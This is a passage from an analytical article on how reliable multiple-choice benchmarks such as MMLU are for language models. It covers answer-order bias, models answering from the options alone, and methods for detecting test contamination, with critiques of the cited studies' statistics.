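| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Position bias hasn't disappeared. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had about the same gap when it answered directly as Llama-2-70B had in 2023. Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but less reliably than Li and colleagues suggest. Working step by step reduced the gap for almost every model, whereas a similar instruction did little for GPT-3.5 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.2 was an exception, and its largest gap, 8.1 points, appeared with five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, for no obvious reason.

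Even a gap of 8.1 points could shift a score on the real test by only 0.2 points, because the correct answers are spread so evenly across the letters. Bias toward certain letters can still lower a score by leading a model to choose a wrong answer when it only weakly favors the correct one, but it can raise a score by almost nothing.

The gaps can be larger in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 in any of the four other languages tested. A multilingual average may therefore include more of these errors than an English score.

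Models that reason at length before answering show the least bias. Li and colleagues call them nearly immune, but they base this on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides broader support from the US law school admission test, where shuffling the options made no meaningful difference to any of eight reasoning models. Across 1,037 questions, the five largest models' scores also varied by less than a point between three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions, and an order to reply with only a letter. The LSAT tests reasoning more than knowledge, but it is also multiple choice.

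For a model that scores around 94% on the English test, reordering the options probably changes the score by well under a point. Lucky guesses contribute only about two points, and a new order mostly changes which guesses succeed rather than how many. The models in these experiments are somewhat weaker than today's best models, which presumably do at least as well.

Answer order matters more on harder tests, where models are unsure more often. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that reordering the options or moving the right answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best with the options in their published order. Lucky guesses alone should not favor that order. One possible explanation is that the models were familiar with the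 published questions.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested how option order affects models that answer immediately, using questions with 20 options. Shuffling all 20 changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers, mostly from one of its three likeliest options to another. Shuffling only those three changed 14.0%, while shuffling only the other 17, which the model gave almost no probability, changed 15.3%. A bias toward certain letters or positions can't explain the last result, because the three likeliest options kept theirs. The order of the unlikely options alone can apparently change a close decision.

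An answer that depends on the order of the options isn't necessarily a blind guess. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning paper with a copy containing a deliberate flaw and had to pick the original. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the strongest position biases, and it often chose correctly in one order but not in the other. In 92% of those cases, its explanation of the correct choice identified the planted flaw.

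## Answering from the options without the question

An option's wording can reveal the answer, for instance when the correct option is the longest, and changing the option's letter doesn't change its wording. A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a test-taker pick the right option without the knowledge the item should test.

The most direct way to look for shortcuts is to hide the question. *Options-only accuracy* is a model's accuracy when it sees only the four options (many papers call it "choices-only accuracy"). If MMLU's options alone gave no clue to the correct answer, options-only accuracy would be about 25%.

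### Where the method came from

Researchers first used this method on language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "Nobody is making music", the answer is contradiction. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) recount in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that in 2018 three groups trained programs on the second sentences alone. The programs beat chance on new examples, even though the second sentence shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. If people who had to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody", a program could learn to link those words with contradiction.

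Hendrycks and colleagues left out a training set partly to keep habits like guessing from the options from helping models. If that worked, a model given five worked examples or none would score close to chance, 25%, when shown only MMLU's answer options.

### Prompting models with the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to test prompted models this way. They gave Llama-2-70B, Falcon-40B, Mixtral-8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2 only the answer options from three tests: MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat the score from always choosing the most common correct letter, so at least three of the four models beat it on MMLU. Larger Llama-2 models did better than smaller ones.

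The biggest effect was on HellaSwag, where Llama-2-70B got 58.5% without seeing the text it was supposed to continue. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two probably differ in style. MMLU's options come mostly from human exams, so this particular cue is less likely there.

*Artifacts or Abduction* then tests three explanations for the results. One is that the models had memorised the test. The researchers showed them each question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options, so that only having memorised the correct letter could help. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This makes it unlikely that they had memorised the letters, but a model that had memorised the *text* of the correct option would fail these prompts and still do well when shown only the options.

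Another explanation is that some options look right or wrong in isolation. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model scored $1/m$ of a point if it accepted $m$ options, including the right one, nothing if it accepted only wrong options, and a quarter of a point if it rejected all four. On MMLU, the models the researchers compared scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so the models must have gained something from comparing the options.

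The last explanation is that models infer the question from the options. When the researchers asked models to write a question to fit the options and then answer it, they did about as well on MMLU as they had with the options alone. They usually did worse with a random question from the same test, so the invented questions were of some use. In 43 ARC items where Llama-2-70B wrote an answerable question and picked the right option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

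### Training a classifier on the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to use cues in the options to pick the right one without seeing the question. When a test had no training set, they trained on a random half of its items and measured accuracy on the other half.

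The trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU. After the usual correction for guessing, that is equivalent to solving about 19% of the items and guessing on the rest. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, which is equivalent to solving about a third. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and machine-written options seem easier to tell from correct ones. The classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

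In one MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature, nine of the ten options are numbers in J/K, and the correct one is 0 with no unit. In another question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell, and the others list about three each.

These scores are a lower bound on how much the options give away. Suppose the correct option is the longest in 40% of four-option items. A classifier that looked only at length would score 40%, and one that also noticed missing units might score higher. Statisticians measure this kind of difference with the *total variation distance*. If a feature $x$ appears with probability $P(x)$ among correct options and $Q(x)$ among wrong ones, the distance is

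$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if correct and wrong options look alike and 1 if they never do. In the example, each wrong option is the longest in 20% of items on average, so the distance for length is 0.2. Considering more features can increase the distance but never reduce it, and any classifier may miss some of them.

GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of the HellaSwag benchmark. Without the context, prompted models did much worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a trained classifier did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%.

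Much of what the classifier learned on MMLU was probably superficial. DeBERTa, an older and far smaller model that presumably contains little knowledge of medicine or law, reached about the same accuracy after the same training. So MMLU contains some shortcuts.

However, the fact that a classifier can learn a cue doesn't show that other models use it. Before its training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when given MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, so it was missing most of the cues it later learned. A model can also fail to use an obvious cue when it sees the question. Given the entropy question with all ten options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, even though the correct answer was the only option without a unit. It had calculated the entropy change of the gas but left out that of the surroundings, which cancels it out.

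### How reasoning models guess

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the options from 1,000 random MMLU items. They provided no worked examples and told the models to use any strategy necessary. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. All 12 scored well above chance. The table shows the percentage correct on MMLU for six of them.

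| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Even so, options-only accuracy clearly stayed above 25%, the level Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to reach by leaving out a training set. These models had no examples in the prompt.

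Across MMLU and two other tests, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when models saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without the question fell from 49.2% to 44.5% under a more standard instruction, apparently because models more often declined to answer.

The researchers then read what Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a large Qwen3 model wrote while choosing answers. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, ruling out options that made no sense, noticing what the options had in common, guessing the question, and using shallow cues. Their published examples come from ARC, whose questions are easier to follow than MMLU's.

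One ARC question is which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, the car engine, because the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

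In another item, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. Trees are the only renewable resource and aluminum is the only metal, so looking for the odd one out doesn't help much. The model compared both possibilities and judged "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" to be the more likely exam question. It correctly chose trees. This required knowing which of the four are renewable, as well as which questions are common on school exams.

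When a model tried to guess an MMLU question from the options, its guess had the same meaning as the original in 77% of cases where it picked the right option and 13% of cases where it picked a wrong one. Guessing the question therefore seems to be a common way to reach the right answer.

These numbers have other possible explanations. A model might choose an option because of a shallow cue and then write a question to fit it. If that option happened to be right, the question would be more likely to match the original. The models might also remember some of the items, though none of their questions matched an original word for word.

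A model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. Checks by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger show that the reasoning fits the answers, but not that it produced them. Given a model's reasoning, GPT-5 identified the option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. In 42 altered ARC items, for example with the correct option printed twice, the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

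Reasoning that relied on shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. The researchers take the MMLU result as a sign that the models consistently used respectable strategies. That doesn't follow, because shallow cues may have worked about as well as other strategies if MMLU contains more cues that lead to the right answer.

### What options-only success shows

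The case against multiple-choice tests goes roughly like this:

1. Models often pick the right option without seeing the question.
2. So the options contain shortcuts, and the items are faulty.
3. So models rely on those shortcuts when they do see the question.
4. So their scores overstate what they know.

The experiments leave little doubt that models can pick the right option without the question, but the rest is more contentious.

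Some of the items are faulty. A test-taker can get the exothermic item right by picking the odd one out, a flaw that better options fixed. The item about trees seems fine. A good exam writer chooses wrong options from the same topic as the right one, which makes the topic easy to guess from them.

A model can answer some items without seeing the question, either by using a shortcut or by inferring what was asked. In an example from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The paper's software reports a shortcut only if models choose correctly from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the original. This excludes cases where the model worked out the question, but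 still counts some lucky guesses.

A model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore it when it is provided. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made this point about language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a program could label from the second sentence alone and edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences could still follow the change. Elazar and colleagues later tested more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on cues in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

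Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They paired questions where each one's correct answer was a wrong option in the other, such as a question answered by "the sun" and another answered by "the rain", and gave both questions the same two options. A model that ignored the question would pick the same option both times and get exactly one right, scoring 50%.

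They found 820 questions like this among 7,611 from six tests of commonsense and school science. A model that owed its high rank to shortcuts should fall in the ranking on these pairs, but the 12 models kept almost the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. That means about 62 or 63 of the 66 possible comparisons between models came out the same way.

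This is good evidence that the leading models didn't rank highest just because they were best at using shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how much knowledge their scores reflect, since the ranking would be the same if all 12 had gained about equally from shortcuts. Balepur and Rudinger didn't test MMLU, but their result seems likely to hold there. They expect it to, because options-only accuracy is lower on MMLU than on the tests they used.

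The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave models the question as well as the options, the reasoning still contained some shallow remarks, such as calling an answer a "textbook example", but these usually came after the model had solved the problem.

Answering from the options alone often takes knowledge. Someone who sees only the four blood vessels in the calcium item might guess that the question is about the thyroid or the glands behind it. If she knew some anatomy, she could then rule out the vein and perhaps one of the arteries. If she instead picked the odd one out, she would choose the vein, which is wrong.

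The 25% options-only score for the half-prepared student in the earlier table of imagined test-takers is right only if knowledge is useless without the question. In practice, she could work out some of the questions from the options and answer them, so an options-only score of 40% could come from a skilled guesser or from someone who knows the subject fairly well.

The best recent models can work out many questions from the answer options alone. *From Small to Large* gave 12 models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus recovered 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the weakest model recovered 9.3%. Models with higher exam scores also recovered more questions, with a correlation of 0.87. The models could have remembered the questions or inferred them from the options. But each model answered between 56% and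 71% of the questions correctly without being able to recover them, so the ability to recover questions can't explain most of the models' correct answers.

Inferring the question from the options does little to inflate a normal MMLU score, because the model is normally given the question. Shortcuts add points only on items that a model couldn't otherwise answer. A model that can infer that a question is about renewable resources, and knows that trees are renewable, would also have answered correctly with the question in front of it.

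### How many points shortcuts could add

No options-only result comes close to 90% on MMLU. The trained classifier scored 39%, and the highest score in the table of prompted models is 49.2%. Shortcuts alone can't explain a score of 94%, but they could still contribute to it.

To estimate how much, suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and chooses from the options alone on the rest, with accuracy $c$. Its total accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)\,c$, so

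$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

When $c$ is 25%, this is the ordinary correction for guessing. The other two columns set $c$ to the accuracy of the trained classifier and of GPT-5 Mini.

| Test-taker | Score | Share known if $c$ = 25% | If $c$ = 39% | If $c$ = 49.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 25.2% | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 81.9% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| A leading model in 2026 | 94.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 88.2% |

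Shortcuts in the answer options could in principle account for most of GPT-3's margin over chance, but only if GPT-3 used them as well as a model trained to do so. That is doubtful, because its smaller versions were given the same options and scored about 25%, which is chance.

For a leading model today, the estimate of what it knows falls from 92% to 88% at worst. The 88% is probably too low, because GPT-5 Mini's 49.2% includes items where it could infer the question and knew the answer, and inferring the question doesn't help when a model lacks the knowledge. But newer models may be better at guessing from the options. If one could get 60% that way, a score of 94% would mean it knew 85% of the answers.

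Another method measures how much weak wrong options help a model that can see the question. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took groups of three MMLU-Pro questions on the same topic, mixed their 30 options into one list, and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the longer list, but one that relied on rejecting the other nine options now has to reject 20 more, including the correct answers to the other two questions.

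Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 89.8% to 88.6%, which is within the variation between different groupings of the questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 5.4 points and the open model Gemma 4 26B lost 20.7. Part of the weaker models' losses comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a random pick from 30 options is right less often than one from ten.

The longer list doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options on a reading test with correct answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list the same length, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice version. The short lists of options had evidently helped the weaker models a fair amount, but the strongest one very little.

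## Questions the model has already seen

The fifth premise is that few of a model's points come from memorizing questions in its training text. Hendrycks and colleagues collected MMLU's questions from free web pages and put the test online with its answers. Developers train models on a large part of the web, so a leading model was very likely trained on some of the test. This inflates its score only if it memorized the answers to questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

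### What counts as contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A flashcard website might reproduce the calcium item word for word, with its options and the correct letter. A near copy might be a translation, a paraphrase, or the same question about a 45-year-old woman instead of a 33-year-old man.

Training a model on a surgery textbook that explains where the parathyroid glands get their blood isn't contamination, even though the book contains the answer to a test question. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to learn from pages like that. Training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions isn't contamination either, because it teaches the format without revealing any of the test's answers.

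Near copies of test questions can help a model almost as much as exact copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which masked or altered test questions raised scores almost as much as clean examples from the same field.

Even training on translated test questions can raise a model's score. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on English multiple-choice questions plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, half or all of the MMLU test questions. They then gave the models the test in English. The last column shows each model's gain as a share of what it had missed before.

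| Model | No translated questions | All translated questions | Share of missed points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 69.0 | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2 | 43.1 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0 | 28.4 | 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 | 6% |

All four models improved. Every version had trained on English questions in the same format, so such practice probably explains little of the gain. But the models still missed most of the questions they had missed before, despite having just trained on a translation of every question, so a model can train on a question without learning its answer.

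It is unclear whether a leading model would gain more or less. It may have seen an item once among trillions of words, which should affect it less than a final round of training on the test. But it may have seen the English original, and large models tend to memorize more. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions a machine translation study in which contamination affected larger models more strongly.

### Practice on the format

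Practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score without adding any knowledge of the subjects. In the 2020 results, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions from other tests and from MMLU's development and validation sets. It scored 32.4%, while a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 without such training scored 26.0%. GPT-2 is older and almost nine times smaller, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain its higher score.

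*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) suggests that practice helps because a model can learn a fact before it can pick that fact from a list. The study tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts in different formats during training. It could complete sentences with them after about 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps.

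Practice with the test format may therefore make a score a more accurate measure of knowledge, because fewer errors come from unfamiliarity with the format. But it distorts comparisons between a model that has had a lot of practice and one that has had little. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes this problem. Today's leading models have presumably all had plenty of practice, so the distortion matters more when comparing a 2026 model with a 2020 one than when comparing two current models.

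### Searching for copies

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions by measuring the probability it gave to their wording. A model gives each next word a high probability when it has memorised a text, so if memorisation were raising scores, GPT-3 should have done better in subjects whose questions it gave a higher probability. It did somewhat worse in them. The correlation between probability and accuracy across subjects was −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them.

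This test was weak because it used one average per subject, so 20 memorised questions in a subject of several hundred would barely have shown up. Hendrycks and colleagues also pointed out that most of their sources printed the questions and the answers on separate pages. That was reassuring in 2020, but it stopped mattering once the dataset itself was online.

Developers more often look for *text overlap*, meaning runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) lists GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 among the models with documented contamination. Checking for overlap is easy to run and understand, but it misses paraphrases and translations. It also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private.

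Outsiders can look for contamination by searching the web for the test questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 513 items, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and searched for the first 150 characters of each question. They counted an item as contaminated if the top five results contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% of the items were contaminated.

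With 513 items, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 points. The figures for single subjects are much less certain. Philosophy has the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is six items out of nine, and the true rate could be from about 30% to 93%. The rule also treats long and short questions differently. A nine-word question contains only two eight-word sequences, so one match is enough for it to qualify, while a seven-word question can never qualify.

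Finding a question through a web search also doesn't prove that it was in a particular model's training data. The company that trained the model may have removed the page from the data, or someone may have posted it after training ended.

### The BenchMarker audit

*BenchMarker*, the software that Balepur and colleagues released in February 2026, searches more thoroughly. It looks up the question together with its correct answer, and a language model judges whether any result contains the item exactly or almost exactly. Pages that only teach the same fact don't count.

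The software has two other detectors. One looks for shortcuts using the method described in the previous section. The other checks questions against 19 rules for writing exams, such as keeping the options similar in length and avoiding vague words. Balepur and colleagues compared the results of all three detectors with human judgements, then ran the detectors on 1,000 random MMLU items. They also tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere on the same items.

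| Flaw | Agreement with people | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) | Share of MMLU items | Accuracy on flawed items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy online | 71% | 0.44 | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| Shortcut | 82% | 0.61 | 12% | 76% | 80% |
| Two or more writing errors | 82% | 0.53 | 64% | 77% | 83% |

The agreement figures for writing errors are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge, but the software uses whichever judge did best on each rule. The share of items with shortcuts is 12% in one set of results and 9% in another, with no explanation for the difference. Models did slightly worse on items with shortcuts, which is further evidence that shortcuts add few points.

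Searching for online copies of the questions is the least reliable way to detect which ones a model has already seen. Two people agreed on 84% of items, while the software and a person agreed on 71%. Most of the software's errors were missed copies. It was right 86% of the time when it reported a copy, but it found only about 56% of the items that people found by hand, so the true share of MMLU that is online is probably well above 45%. Many of the copies are on flashcard and tutoring sites.

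This may also explain why Reddy M and Karmakar found only 13.8%. They used a search service called Tavily, which did much worse than Google in Balepur and colleagues' tests, and they searched for only the start of each question.

Searching public collections of training text for exact matches did little better than chance at predicting what people found online. The two methods may disagree partly because a page can be on the web but missing from a given collection.

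### Why the online items might be easier

The ten models scored 10 points higher on questions with a copy online. If memory caused the whole difference, copies added about 4.5 points to their average score, because 45% of the questions had one. The real effect could be larger because the software missed many copies. The "clean" group therefore includes questions that the models may also have seen, which narrows the gap.

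But the questions found online may be easier. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training text, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people copy them. They give no data for this, though it seems plausible. A question about the four chambers of the heart will end up on more flashcards than one about a rare enzyme. The web also has more ordinary teaching material about the heart, so a model could know the answer without having seen the question.

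Balepur and colleagues also estimated each item's difficulty with a method from educational testing. By this measure, the online items were easier. But the estimates come from the same ten models' answers, so they can't show whether the models knew the answers or remembered the questions.

The results for other tests are more informative. About 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was online, but models scored 76% on those items and 78% on the rest. On mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, they scored 74% on the online items and 79% on the others. On ARC, the school science test, they scored higher on the online items, 90% compared with 87%. Some of these samples are small, but if online copies reliably raised scores by 10 points, similar gains should appear on these tests.

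Removing the contaminated items from all 12 tests in the audit did not change the order of the ten models, even though the top two were only 0.4 points apart. GPT-5's average fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. Removing the same number of items at random lowered it to 87.1%, so hardly any of the drop was due to contamination. By contrast, removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by two places.

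Contamination seems to have had little effect on the overall ranking. This is weaker evidence about MMLU than it appears, because MMLU supplied only 1,000 of the questions and most of the other tests had few copies online. As with shortcuts, a ranking also wouldn't show contamination that raised every model's score equally.

Reddy M and Karmakar give their own estimate of the gain, from 3.0 points in the humanities to 5.4 in STEM. They didn't measure it. They multiplied a typical accuracy by the share of contaminated items and then by 0.4:

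$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{contaminated share} \times 0.4$$

For STEM, this is 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 points. The factor of 0.4 amounts to assuming that a model would lose 40% of its correct answers on contaminated items if it had never seen them. A model that scores 94% would then get only 56% of those items right, which is hard to believe when it does so well on everything else.

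### Guessing a hidden option

Another approach is to test whether the model has memorized the questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes one such test, TS-Guessing, which Chunyuan Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023. The researcher hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. A student who knows anatomy can name the right artery but has no obvious way to know which wrong arteries the examiner listed. A model that reproduces the hidden option may therefore have seen the question before.

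Reddy M and Karmakar ran this test on their 513 items with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They told the model which option was correct and counted a success if its reply shared at least half of the hidden option's words. In a second task, they removed the longest word from the question and asked the model to supply it. They flagged an item if the model succeeded at either task, which happened for 72.5% of items on average. They conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of the items.

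That conclusion is much too strong, because many of the gaps are easy to fill. If the word "chromosomes" is missing from "How many chromosomes do all human somatic cells contain?", anyone who has studied biology can supply it. The paper's baseline is picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which the models easily beat. A fairer comparison would be with well-read people who had never seen the test.

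Hidden options can be predictable too. Every item in Moral Scenarios has the same four options, so the three visible ones always reveal the fourth. It is also easy to match half of an option's words when the options are short or similar. If we count only exact reproductions of a wrong option, the average falls to 14.2%, and some of those matches must also come from predictable options.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring problem. Its replies shared half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model's, but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. The other five models supplied the missing word at least half the time. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning that R1 stored the ideas in the test without the wording. More likely, R1 wrote long replies, which often contain half of the right words but never match exactly.

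The hidden-option test is more convincing with a control group of new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing tests, including the machine learning part of MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with recent models having seen the older questions, but the options in the new questions may also have been harder to predict.

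The test can mistake a good guess for memory, and it can also miss contamination that researchers put there on purpose. When Abbas and colleagues used a version of it on the models they had trained on Arabic translations, it gave a strong signal for Llama at the two higher levels of exposure but mostly none for the other three models. They also tried a test that uses word probabilities to look for text a model predicts suspiciously well. It did worse than chance on MMLU at every level of exposure.

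### Rewording the question

If a model relies on memorized wording, rewording the questions should lower its score. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was an ordinary paraphrase. The other described key people or things instead of naming them, for example calling the parathyroid "the gland that controls calcium."

On average, the six models scored 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, a total fall of 7.0 points. The averages hide large differences:

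| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

Some of these numbers can't be accurate measures of the models' knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored close to chance, and GPT-4o scored about 25 points below its usual level on the full test. The scoring program probably misread many of their answers. The average drop is also 11.5 points in the paper's second table, by subject, instead of 7.0, even though both tables cover the same models and questions.

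The sample is also small. If a new wording changes the result on 20 of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. The drops of 14.6 points for Qwen and Llama are probably real, but most of the others could be due to chance.

Even a real fall in scores has more than one possible cause. An indirect question requires the reader to first work out what it refers to. A paraphrase can also lose a detail that the answer depends on, especially in law, where one changed fact may reverse the outcome. Reddy M and Karmakar do not describe having people check that the answers stayed the same.

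They attribute the falls to memory because the largest, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, which they describe as heavily contaminated. But the law and ethics subjects they tested were Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and neither is among the 15 most contaminated subjects in their web search. The high contamination rates they cite are for Professional Accounting and Philosophy.

Rewording is still useful, but to learn more from it, researchers would need several hundred questions, people to check each new version, and a set of unpublished questions reworded in the same way. A 5-point drop on both sets would mean the rewording had made the questions harder, while a drop on only the published set would probably mean the model had memorized the original wording.

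### "None of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in 13,346 MMLU items with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that remembers the original answer can't find it in the list, so it has to reject the other three options. The researchers made the same change to an unpublished Spanish university entrance exam. The table shows results for five of the 16 models, with both tests in English.

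| Model | MMLU | MMLU, changed | Private exam | Private exam, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had relied heavily on memory. But the models also lost 50% on the private exam, which they can't have seen, so something other than memory must explain most of the drop.

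One likely cause of the drop is that models avoid the new option, "none of the others". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the changed items, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing memorised answers alone would not push a model's score below that level. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned to avoid the option because it is usually wrong in the exams they learn from.

The change also makes the questions harder. A student can answer the original calcium item just by recognising the thyrocervical trunk, but for the changed one she has to rule out all three other vessels, including the external carotid artery, which also supplies part of the thyroid. Some exam questions ask for the best answer, and once it is gone, the second best may look acceptable. Balepur and colleagues list rules for question writers, taken from research on exams, and one is to avoid "none of the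 above" altogether. Nobody gave the changed questions to people in this study, so we don't know how far human scores would fall.

The extra 7 percentage points lost on MMLU could come from memorization, but the two exams also differ in other ways. Some of the private questions have only three options, so there are two wrong answers to reject instead of three.

Translated questions offer another check, because models are less likely to have seen them. If memory matters, changing the answer should lower scores less on translations than on the originals. Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that it did, but their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, scores fell by 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in the original English. On the private exam, they fell by 50.2% in the English translation and 49.8% in the original Spanish. These differences are too small to mean much.

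The MMLU scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, fell the least. Both models are far behind the current leaders, which would probably handle the extra option even better.

### A replacement with a secret test set

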